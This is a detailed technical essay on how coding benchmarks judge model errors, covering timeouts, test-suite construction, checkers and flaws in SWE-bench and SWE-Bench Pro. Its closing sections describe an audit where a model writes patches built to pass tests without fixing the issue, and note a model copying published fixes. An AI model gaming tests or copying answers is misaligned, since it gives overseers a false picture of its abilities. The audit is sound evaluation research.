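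To check that the new tests were reasonable, the researchers ran them on human solutions they had already verified as correct. They marked a correctness test for removal if more than 20% of these solutions timed out on it. The threshold was 90% for optimization tests, where a timeout is useful information unless nearly every solution times out. They removed at most a quarter of a problem's new tests, starting with the worst. Of the 12,275 original problems, 2,723 remained after the full cleaning process, and 1,302 of those had enough spread in running times to rank programs by speed. The researchers used 1,000 of these for training and 302 for evaluation.

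The benchmark's measure combines correctness with speed relative to humans. The grader ranks a program against human solutions on each optimization test, averages these ranks, and compares the result with the human solutions' average ranks. To pass at *p*50, a program must be correct and rank in the fastest 50%, while at *p*30 it must be correct and rank in the fastest 30%. *p*100 has no speed requirement, and a timeout on an optimization test doesn't count against the program.

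The table gives error rates for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta, after three kinds of RL. The first rewards passing the original tests, the second adds the new tests, and the third rewards only correct programs that rank in the fastest 30%.

| Criterion | Standard RL | Standard RL, added tests | Speed-aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*100 (correct) | 30.2% | 28.5% | 29.8% |
| *p*50 | 69.3% | 64.4% | 49.6% |
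| *p*30 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 69.1% |
| *p*10 | 96.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |

At *p*50, the pass rate rises from 30.7% under standard RL to 50.4% under speed-aware RL, so the error rate falls from 69.3% to 49.6%, a 28% reduction. At *p*100, the error rate falls by 0.4 points, or about 1%. Differences of less than about 1.6 points could be chance variation between training runs, so correctness is effectively unchanged. Almost all of the 28% reduction comes from the model writing faster programs rather than solving more problems.

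Part of the gain comes from the better tests. Compared with standard RL on the same added tests, speed-aware RL cuts errors at *p*50 by 23%, while its error rate at *p*100 is 1.3 points higher, which is again within the noise.

On LiveCodeBench, pass@1 fell from 56.4% to 53.9%, which means about 6% more errors. It fell by 4.0 points on hard problems and 1.9 points on medium ones, and barely changed on easy ones. Chambon and colleagues point out that the benchmark scores correctness but not efficiency, and that its limited number of problems makes a drop of this size uncertain.

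The size of the gain also depends on the assumed speed of the machine. The researchers kept the programs fixed and shifted their timing calibration to imitate faster and slower machines. In relative terms, the speed-aware model's pass rate at *p*50 was about 15% higher than the standard model's with a very fast machine and 64% higher with the normal calibration. With a much slower machine, the advantage reached 100% to 200%, depending on the criterion.

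### Should slow code count as an error?

In a programming contest, a program that needs eight minutes for a valid input has failed the task, because the problem statement sets a time limit and a maximum input size. Speed also matters for much practical code that has no written limit. For example, a report that takes all night to load is of little use.

The case for counting a timeout as an error is weaker when the prompt doesn't specify a speed requirement or input size. A HumanEval problem requires a function that returns the right result, and the evaluator picks the time limit, often just to stop endless loops. If a correct function fails because it took eleven seconds, the failure reflects the evaluator's choice more than the model's code. The *p*50 criterion is even further from the ordinary meaning of an error, because it fails correct programs that are slower than the median human solution.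 By construction, about half of the correct human solutions fail it too.

It seems best to count a timeout as an error when the task states a limit or makes the expected input size clear, and otherwise to report correct but slow programs separately. If a paper reports only a combined error rate, readers can't tell whether RL taught the model to solve more problems or to solve the same ones faster. Both are useful improvements, but "28% fewer errors" is likely to be read as meaning that the model solves more problems.

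### Settings to report and a rerun test

To make a timeout rate reproducible, a paper needs to state:

- the time limit, and whether it applies to each test or to the whole suite;
- whether the clock measures elapsed time or processor time, which leaves out periods when other jobs are running;
- the memory limit;
- the language version and any compiler settings;
- the processor, the number of programs running at once, and whether the model shares the machine;
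- the largest input sizes, and whether any tests target an algorithm's worst case;
- what the grader does when the sandbox fails, including the number of retries.

An evaluator can then check how many verdicts are unstable:

1. Select every program that timed out, and every passing program whose slowest test used more than half the limit.
2. Run each of them five times at the original limit on an otherwise idle machine, mixing programs from before and after RL in random order.
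3. Call a program unstable if its verdict changes between these runs, and calculate the error rate twice, once with all unstable programs passing and once with all of them failing.
4. Give the programs that timed out all five times a much longer limit, and report those that now pass as correct but slow.

Step 1 includes passing programs because rerunning only the timeouts would bias the error rate downwards. Programs that timed out by chance could pass on the second run, while programs that passed by chance would keep their pass. Mixing the two models' programs in step 2 prevents a busy day from affecting only one model. Chambon and colleagues similarly shuffled the tests for all their models into shared runs, together with human solutions as a fixed point of comparison.

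Suppose a model before RL fails on 500 of 1,000 programs, including 80 timeouts. On the idle machine, 20 of the 80 pass every time, 10 pass on some runs and fail on others, and 50 always time out. The programs that passed before still pass. The error rate is then between 47% and 48% instead of 50%. If the model after RL has an error rate of 46% and its verdicts don't change between runs, the apparent reduction of 4 points shrinks to between 1 and 2.

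## Tests for standalone programming problems

Even with generous limits on an idle machine, a verdict depends on which inputs the grader tries and which outputs it accepts. Evaluators rarely have the tests that a problem's author used. Contest sites such as Codeforces keep their tests private, and AtCoder stopped publishing its tests in December 2024. Most benchmarks and training sets therefore use tests that someone else made later, and which wrong programs those tests miss depends on how they were made.

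### Making the inputs

The simplest method is to write tests by hand, as in HumanEval and MBPP. A person who understands the problem can pick inputs that expose errors, but this takes time, so hand-written suites tend to be small. MBPP, for example, has three tests per problem.

Mutation creates test inputs by making random changes to existing ones, such as adding one to a number or repeating an element of a list. This takes little compute, but the new inputs often break the problem's rules. For example, a problem might ask for an order in which to do a set of tasks when some depend on others. The dependencies must not form a circle, but a random change can easily create one. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a *validator* for each CodeContests problem, a program that checks whether an input follows the rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million mutated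 tests in CodeContests passed.

A language model can also write test inputs directly, as in TACO, a training set of about 26,000 contest problems. The model can use a problem's rules to produce unusual cases, but it can't write out a graph with a million points. Test suites made this way therefore contain mostly small inputs and don't catch programs that are too slow.

The newest suites mostly use generator programs. The model writes a short program that prints an input, and the evaluator runs it as often as needed with different random seeds. This solves the size problem, but random inputs rarely have the special structure that exposes a particular mistake.

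Adding more random inputs helps less and less. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, model this with two quantities: *p*, the average chance that one test exposes a wrong program, and *ρ*, the correlation between tests. They treat *n* correlated tests as a smaller number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff

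Suppose *p* is 10% and *ρ* is 0.05. If the tests were independent, 50 of them would expose 99.5% of wrong programs. With the correlation, 50 tests expose about 78%, 100 expose 83% and 1,000 expose 87%, and the share never exceeds 88% however many tests are run. The formula is an approximation. The plateau occurs because random inputs expose some wrong programs almost every time and others almost never, so after the first few dozen tests, most of the wrong programs still passing are ones that random inputs hardly ever expose. Ma and colleagues found a similar plateau when they ran random tests on wrong human submissions to contest problems.

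### Computing the expected outputs

The usual way to get an expected output is to run a reference solution on the input. This works only if the reference is right. When Liu and colleagues, who found the bug in ChatGPT's `common`, checked HumanEval's own reference solutions, they found defects in 18 of the 164. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were very slow. One of them decides whether a date is valid and contains this condition:

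```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

HumanEval's reference solution for a date-validation problem rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December, because Python evaluates `and` before `or`. None of HumanEval's original tests for this problem revealed the mistake. If an evaluator had used this solution to compute the expected output for 31 December, every correct program would have failed that test.

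Tests are much less reliable when a language model writes the expected output as well as the input. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote complete tests this way, and only 23% to 42% of each model's tests agreed with a set of known correct programs. Ma and colleagues also found that models' solutions passed such tests too easily. A model that misunderstands a problem can make the same mistake in the program and in the expected output.

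If no reference solution exists, a model can write a brute-force one that tries every possibility. Such a program is easier to get right than a fast one, but it works only on small inputs. He and colleagues used one to compute outputs for ten unusual small inputs, and added one maximum-size input that a program passes just by finishing in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, these eleven tests had a false positive rate of 17.7%, compared with 32.5% for tests whose inputs and outputs a model wrote together.

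### EvalPlus and the first large correction

In 2023, Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval with a tool called EvalPlus. The tool prompted ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing inputs to get more demanding ones. It then mutated the resulting inputs, about 30 per problem, to get about 1,000 more. For 83 problems, the researchers wrote conditions that every input had to meet, such as *n* > 0, and discarded inputs that broke them. They also rewrote all the reference solutions. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average. By their count the original has 9.6, slightly more than the usual figure of 7.7, probably because the tests for four problems each run over 100 random checks.

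The table gives strict error rates for one program per problem, written with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.6% | 23.8% |
| ChatGPT | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34B) | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34B) | 28.7% | 32.9% |
| CodeGen (16B) | 67.1% | 73.2% |

GPT-4's error rate doubled when the tests changed but the model stayed the same. Across the 26 models studied, pass rates under greedy decoding fell by up to 23% in relative terms.

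Liu and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that the ranking changed because both CodeLlama models, WizardCoder and Phind, overtook ChatGPT. On HumanEval+, WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by two problems out of 164, and Phind leads by six after trailing by three on HumanEval. When the researchers sampled many programs per problem, Phind was ahead of ChatGPT on both benchmarks and WizardCoder was behind on both, so the order of the three didn't change. The drop in score from HumanEval to HumanEval+ did vary between models, though. Under greedy decoding, Phind lost 4 points and GPT-4 lost 12. A comparison of a model before and after RL could shift in the same way if the two versions make different kinds of mistakes.

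Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues picked a small subset that covered the same parts of the reference solution and rejected the same wrong programs from other models. This subset, with about 16 tests per problem, produced more than 80% of the drop for both GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

### The HardTests method

EvalPlus works on short functions, whose inputs are mostly simple. He and colleagues developed a method for contest problems, HardTestGen, and used it to build a dataset called HardTests. For each problem, it goes through these steps:

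1. The researchers collect up to eight human-written programs that are supposed to be correct.
2. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs, imitating the examples in the problem description.
3. GPT-4o writes a generator for random inputs within the stated ranges, and the system runs it 20 times. If the answers fall into categories, such as Yes and No, GPT-4o writes a separate generator for each category, and the system runs each one ten times. Without this, nearly every random input might have the answer No, and a program that always printed No would pass.
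4. GPT-4o describes several flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would break them. One problem asks whether a number is the sum of two positive even integers. A careless program says Yes to every even number, so the generator returns 2, for which the answer is No.
5. A validator, also written by GPT-4o, removes inputs that break the problem's rules.
6. The system runs the human programs on the remaining inputs. If two programs agree on more than 90% of them, it keeps the inputs on which they agree, with the agreed outputs.

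GPT-4o also writes the special checkers that 25.4% of the problems need. The other problems use a text comparison that ignores spaces at the ends of lines.

The method produces 39 tests per problem on average and costs about 23 cents per problem. The method succeeded for 82% of the 32,500 problems the researchers tried. The most common reason for failure was that all the supposedly correct programs were wrong, which happened for 6.6% of problems.

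For programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, precision averaged 42% with only the ten small inputs. Adding the random inputs raised it to 65%, and also adding the inputs designed to break flawed solutions raised it to 79%. Recall stayed at about 92%, so the additional tests rejected few correct programs.

### Checking suites against official verdicts

He and colleagues needed trusted verdicts to measure precision and recall. They used 653 problems from AtCoder, for which they had an archive of official tests, and 600 from Codeforces, where they submitted programs to the site's judge. Three models wrote ten programs per problem. The table gives the averages over four difficulty levels and the precision on the hardest level.

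| Test suite | Graded model | Precision | Recall | Precision, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61% | 79% | 18% |
| TACO | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70% | 79% | 34% |
| TACO | GPT-4o | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52% | 86% | 11% |
| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 62% | 90% | 24% |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o | 85% | 89% | 58% |
| HardTests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79% | 92% | 56% |
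| HardTests | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 82% | 95% | 60% |
| HardTests | GPT-4o | 93% | 96% | 82% |

On the hardest problems, more than 80% of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. Even among the programs that passed HardTests, 44% were wrong.

The Codeforces results call for some caution. Submitting programs was slow, so the researchers submitted only 5% of them on problems where the three suites agreed and 50% where they conflicted. They describe computing precision from the combined verdicts and mention no weighting for the different sampling rates. Without weighting, the precision figures could be far off. Suppose 1,000 programs pass all three suites and 95% of them are correct, while another 100 pass only TACO and 20% of those are correct. TACO's true precision is then 88%, but combining 50 programs from each group without weighting would give 57.5%. TACO's precision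 for the 7B model was in fact lower on Codeforces (50%) than on AtCoder (71%), where the researchers could run every program, although the problems also differed. The AtCoder figures are therefore more reliable, and HardTests is ahead there too, with 85% for the 7B model.

### Why precision changes with the model

The same TACO tests have a precision of 61% for one model and 88% for another. Part of the reason is familiar from the earlier example of 100 programs: precision rises when more of a model's programs are correct. If *c* is the share of correct programs, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-accept rate, then:

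precision = cR / (cR + (1 − c)F)

On the hardest problems, TACO's precision was 18% for the 7B model and 63% for GPT-4o. The formula gives about these values if the false-accept rate is 8.5% for both models and 2% of the 7B model's programs and 16% of GPT-4o's are correct. The 2% and 16% are invented, but a gap of this size is plausible for hard problems.

The false-accept rate can also change from one model to another, because models make different mistakes. With TACO's small inputs, the rate will be high for a model that often writes correct but slow programs and may be low for one that mostly gets the logic wrong.

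RL can change both the share of correct programs and the mix of mistakes. Suppose a test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, and training raises the share of correct programs from 10% to 20%. Before training, 27% of programs pass and a third of those are correct. After training, 34% pass and 53% of those are correct. An evaluator who applied the original model's precision of one third to the trained model would estimate that 11% of its programs both pass and are correct, when the real figure is 18%.

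### Tests built from wrong programs

HardTestGen prompts a model to come up with flawed solutions. Contest sites also have many real ones, which Ma and colleagues use in a method called SAGA. SAGA gives a language model ten correct human solutions per problem, along with pairs of submissions in which the same person first failed and then succeeded. The correct solutions show which boundary cases people guard against, and the pairs show typical mistakes. The model then writes scripts that generate inputs aimed at these cases, and a reference solution computes the outputs.

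The evaluation of SAGA used 270 recent contest problems with about 41 wrong human submissions each. Each method had 50 tests per problem. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong submissions that the tests reject, or one minus the false-accept rate. *Verifier accuracy* is the share of problems for which the tests reject every known wrong submission.

| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
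|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |
| Random generators, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| EvalPlus | 71.12% | 15.15% |

SAGA's test suites rejected 90.62% of wrong submissions, but on two thirds of the problems they accepted at least one. If the misses had been spread evenly, almost every problem would have had one, because the chance of rejecting 41 wrong programs in a row at that rate is only about 2%. The misses must therefore be concentrated in certain problems, so an average detection rate can hide a group of problems with very poor tests.

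Better tests also changed models' scores. On 101 AtCoder problems shared with LiveCodeBench, SAGA's tests lowered average pass@1 by 9.56% in relative terms, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking. Separately, Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own judge. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

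The detection rate depends heavily on which wrong programs an auditor uses. Most failed submissions contain common mistakes that almost any test reveals. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark, TC-Bench, to avoid this. For each problem, they made a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test, and entered 1 where the program fails and 0 where it passes. A small example from their paper looks like this:

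| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and C fail on the same tests, so keeping both adds nothing. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is 3. Luo and colleagues keep a number of wrong programs equal to the rank and choose ones whose failures overlap as little as possible. They also discard programs that fail more than 80% of the official tests. Rejecting every program in the table takes at most as many tests as the rank. Here, tests 3 and 4 are enough to reject all four programs.

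TC-Bench contains 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems. Tests from the best combination of model and method, Claude 4 with HardTestGen, rejected 63% of them. In a comparison on 100 problems, tests from random and edge-case generators in the style of LiveCodeBench had a false-accept rate close to zero on an unfiltered collection of wrong programs but a little under 50% on TC-Bench. Neither rate applies directly to a particular model, because its mistakes may be more or less obvious than those in either set. TC-Bench is therefore more useful for comparing test suites than for estimating how many of a model's wrong programs will pass.

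### Tests that get harder in rounds

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, write new tests in response to programs that models have already produced. They start with rewritten contest problems. For each problem, a language model writes about 20 tests, generating the inputs and expected outputs together, and eight models then write eight programs each. In each round, a language model sees a few of these 64 programs and their results, and writes tests for cases that the existing suite misses. It also writes tests to distinguish programs that have behaved alike so far.

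After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had risen from 10.76 to 35.04, and pass@1 had fallen from 43.80% to 31.22%. The strict error rate therefore rose from 56.20% to 68.78%, although the programs came from the same pool. The tests alone caused this 12.6-point increase, which is larger than many of the reductions that papers report from RL.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate doesn't by itself show that the tests are better, since wrong expected outputs would lower it too. Their main protection against this is to drop any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. With 64 programs, this removes tests that six or fewer pass. On a hard problem where only four programs are correct, the rule would discard a valid test that only those four pass. It could also keep a wrong test if seven programs share a misunderstanding and give the wrong answer the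 test expects, and every correct program would then fail it.

The researchers do not formally guarantee that the tests are correct, and their evidence comes partly from training results. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the final tests averaged 49.0 on outside benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for one trained on the initial tests. This suggests that the new tests are more useful for training, but it doesn't show how many of the additional rejections were correct. Comparing the outputs of a sample of rejected programs with those of trusted solutions would measure that more directly.

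In *ACE* (2026), one model writes both programs and adversarial inputs, and a similar filter removes any test that every candidate program fails. Such tests are often invalid, but some may be valid and too hard for all the candidates.

*Code-A1* rewards its test-writing model for making the code model fail, so the tests change throughout training. The pass rate during such a run can't measure progress. A flat pass rate could mean that the code model has learned nothing, or that it has improved as fast as the tests have become harder. To compare two versions of a model, an evaluator has to grade both with the same fixed set of tests.

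### How correct programs fail

A suite with too few tests usually makes a model look better than it is. Invalid inputs, wrong expected outputs and overly strict comparisons make it look worse.

Wang and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts, covering 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions. They also rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones, so an audit that used only wrong programs would have rated these tests as excellent. A model's error rate on such a problem stays near 100% however much the model improves. The researchers found that the main causes were invalid test inputs and missing checkers for problems with several valid answers.

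He et al. report much higher recall for CodeContests, between 84% and 93% on their Codeforces problems. The two studies used different problems and programs, but this may not explain the whole gap, since they may also have compared outputs differently.

To replace the faulty tests, Wang and colleagues had one language model write programs that generate test inputs and another write validators that check them. When a validator rejected an input, the first model received the input and the reason. The resulting dataset is CodeContestsPlus, which reduced timeouts in training, as described in the previous section. Its smallest version has 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as the original. Even so, it had over 80% more problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Some invalid inputs remain, because a validator can't enforce a rule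 that the model overlooked when writing it.

A Codeforces problem that He and colleagues use as an example shows what a checker does. Given two numbers *l* and *r*, a program has to print two different numbers *x* and *y* between them such that *y* is divisible by *x*. Suppose *l* is 3 and *r* is 10, and the reference solution prints "3 6". A checker can ignore the reference and test the conditions directly:

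```python
def check(l, r, x, y):
    in_range = l <= x <= r and l <= y <= r
    return in_range and x != y and y % x == 0
```

| Program's output | Exact comparison with "3 6" | Checker | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 6 | pass | pass | yes |
| 4 8 | fail | pass | yes |
| 3 7 | fail | fail | no |
| 2 4 | fail | fail | no |

Exact comparison falsely rejects a program that prints "4 8". A model could also lower its error rate on this problem just by learning to print the smallest valid pair, as the reference does. But a faulty checker can cause false accepts. If the checker above only required *x* and *y* to be at least 1, it would accept "2 4".

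Decimal answers cause similar trouble. One AtCoder problem asks for a division and allows an error of up to 0.001. A model's correct program printed ten decimal places and failed TACO's tests because TACO compares the output text exactly.

### What an official judge can settle

A contest site's judge runs a program on the problem setters' tests, with the site's own checker and limits. Its verdict settles whether the program would have been accepted in the contest. The verdict is usually the best available evidence of whether the program is correct, and an evaluator can use it to find mistakes in a public test suite.

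Passing the official tests doesn't prove that a program is correct on every input, and the tests themselves can be wrong. Wang and colleagues mention that one problem in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a major university contest, had an incorrect test. Official tests can also miss faults. Luo and colleagues found programs whose only failures on the official tests were wrong answers, but which crashed or timed out on generated tests, even when the researchers reduced the load on the machine. The judges had already correctly rejected these programs, but a program with only the hidden fault might have passed.

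A timeout on the judge's machine is also weak evidence of how a program would perform under different limits. A judge can't check solutions to HumanEval or other problems that never appeared on a contest site, and, as He and colleagues point out, it is too slow to provide rewards during training.

If a generated test rejects a program that the judge accepts, either the test or the judge could be wrong. If the test's input follows the problem's rules and several independent correct programs agree on the answer, the program is wrong despite the judge's verdict.

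### Choosing or auditing a suite

An evaluator who has to choose between suites, or find out how far to trust one, can work in this order:

1. Read a sample of problems and note the input rules, the largest allowed sizes and whether several answers are valid. Check that the suite has a validator, some large inputs and a checker where one is needed.
2. Run known correct programs. Use several per problem, from different authors, and include ones that print different valid answers. Luo and colleagues use eight, chosen from the fastest, because an invalid input can still produce an output from any single program, while a slow program can time out on a valid test and make it look invalid.
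3. Investigate every correct program that fails, and repair the input, expected output or checker responsible.
4. Run known wrong programs. Include trivial ones, such as a program that always prints No, but take most from the models under study, both before and after RL.
5. Calculate recall and the false-accept rate for each problem as well as overall. Remove problems with very poor tests before comparing the models, so that the result can't influence the choice.
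6. Draw a random sample of passing programs from each model and get trusted verdicts for them, from an official judge if possible. This gives a separate precision figure for each model.
7. Fix the suite and its version, and grade all the models' programs with it.

Small samples can give false confidence in steps 2 and 4. If ten correct programs all pass, the true recall could still be as low as 74%, because a suite with that recall would pass all ten about 5% of the time. If 100 correct programs all pass, the lower limit rises to 97%. Ten programs per problem are enough to find a suite that rejects nearly everything, like those Wang and colleagues found, but estimating recall reliably requires pooling results from many problems.

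## Tests for fixes to real software projects

The tests for a fix to an existing program come from the developers who originally repaired it, rather than from a contest judge. The task description is often a few lines that a user wrote when something broke. The tests fit the developers' repair, which may do more than the description asks or do it in a way the description doesn't specify.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

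Each SWE-bench task is based on an issue that developers have already fixed. A user reported the issue, and a developer submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the project) containing a fix and new tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It can edit any file but never sees the new tests. Its edits form a *patch*, and the developers' fix is called the *gold patch*.

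The grader applies the model's patch, adds the developers' tests and runs two groups of them, as OpenAI explains:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. They check that the issue is solved.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They check that the rest of the project still works.

A patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes. In one task, the function `kernS` in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that text and checks the result, so any working fix passes, however the model wrote it.

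The grader also has to read the results from the log that the tests print. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's code for this step often misread comments in the log as test names. The error affected 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting it changed 79 recorded passes to failures, with the same patches and tests.

### Why one developer's tests make an uneven grader

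Developers write tests to check their own change, and the tests can depend on details that other programmers are unlikely to reproduce. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. If a model's fix produces the right diagrams but uses a helper with a different name, the test file will crash on its import line before checking any diagrams.

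Tests can also check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. In another SymPy task, the developers' pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

Both mistakes produce false rejects. A task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, led to a false accept instead. The issue asked that an existing curve-fitting function handle missing values in either of two lists, *x* and *y*. The developers' test had missing values in both lists. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that passed this test but raised an error when only *x* had missing values.

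A single error rate over all tasks can hide both kinds of mistake.

### How many tests reject correct fixes

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. Three developers labelled each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI used the most severe label. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark, so changing the tasks alone lowered its strict error rate from 84% to about 67%. Some of the drop may come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

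Many unfair tasks passed the screening. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks to have serious flaws in the tests or the description.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
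|---|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce unstated details of the code | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check functions the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Because o3 solved those consistently, their tests can't be rejecting every reasonable fix, but they may still accept wrong ones.

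Epoch AI, a research group, put the share of flawed tasks lower, at 5% to 10%, partly because the project's maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. That is good evidence that those fixes work, but little evidence about the problem OpenAI found, which is that tests can reject other correct fixes.

A model can pass a flawed task by reproducing an answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new option that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning contained information about the option from the project's release notes. On such tasks, a lower error rate partly reflects what was in the model's training data.

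### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after a similar audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were marked as broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

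These percentages refer to the whole benchmark, so they are comparable to the 16% for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4%. Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks and would have missed any flaw that the filter missed. The 30% also combines flaws that make correct fixes fail with flaws that let incorrect fixes pass, so subtracting 30 points from a model's error rate would not correct it. The engineers' most common label was "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass. They applied it to 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents applied it to 4.1%.

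Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a repaired version of the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They changed 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, which leaves 642. The 480 changed or discarded tasks make up 66% of the original set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures count different things. For 223 of the changed tasks, the only specific change was to files that control the grading, for example so that the grader runs only the relevant tests. Another 15 changes fixed no defect.

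If a test checked behaviour that the description left out, the engineers added the behaviour to the description rather than weaken the test. They usually discarded a task if the test itself was at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then tried to solve each task whose description had changed, and the change stayed only if this solution passed the tests.

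Two examples show how much a repair can matter. One task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. For an application with an unreadable name, the description led models to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No model solved the task until the description included an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All five models that Dan and colleagues tried then solved it. In the other example, every correct fix had to edit a file that the developers' tests also replaced. The old grader couldn't add the tests on top of the model's version, so it recorded a failure. Two models lost 44 passes to this kind of conflict. The new grader restores the file before adding the tests and passes the same patches.

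The repaired benchmark also blocks internet access while the model works. Tests cannot detect when a model has copied the published fix, because that fix is correct. During the repairs, a model had copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once the engineers blocked the site it had copied from, it still solved only 237 of them.

With these repairs, the best system, Claude Opus 5, failed only 4 of the 642 tasks, and the weakest of the eleven tested failed 12.8%. A strong model would therefore have almost no errors left for RL to remove, although error rates on a harder subset of 51 tasks still range from 2% to 47%.

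### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because the tests were too weak, but they wrote almost no new tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weak tests directly, by having a language model attack them. The November 2026 version of this audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and works like this:

1. The attacking model gets the text of the issue, the tests that a fix has to turn from failing to passing, and the opening 30 lines of the gold patch. It writes up to three patches meant to pass without solving the issue.
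2. The benchmark's own grader runs these patches.
3. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the gold patch, ignoring spaces and comments, and drops any that match.
4. For the rest, a second model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs twice with the gold patch, to drop inputs whose results vary, and once with the attacker's patch.
5. If any result differs, the task counts as accepting a behaviourally different patch.

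| Attacking model | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. Running the patches against the gold patch changes the result considerably. On three tasks, the only "wrong" patches from Sonnet 4 that passed were the correct fix. Without steps 3 to 5, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6%. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 31% of its passing patches were the gold fix, because solving the problem is often the shortest way to pass a test.

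The rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% because the attacker improved, with no change to the tests, so it is meaningless unless the attacker is named. The rate is a share of tasks, so it doesn't mean that 57.8% of ordinary passing patches are wrong. A model that tries to solve the issue may never write the kind of patch the attacker looked for. A different result isn't always wrong, because an issue often leaves some behaviour open, so the last column of the table is the safer measure. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

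Rajan then used 134 public submissions to the benchmark to test whether models do better on tasks with weak tests. The submissions' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that one run of Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap is more simply explained by which tasks Sonnet could pass than by weak tests inflating scores. Sonnet could exploit a task only if it could pass the tests at all, and all 28 were among the 32 that it passed in some way. Using all 32 instead of the 28 gives nearly the same gap, 27.1 points.

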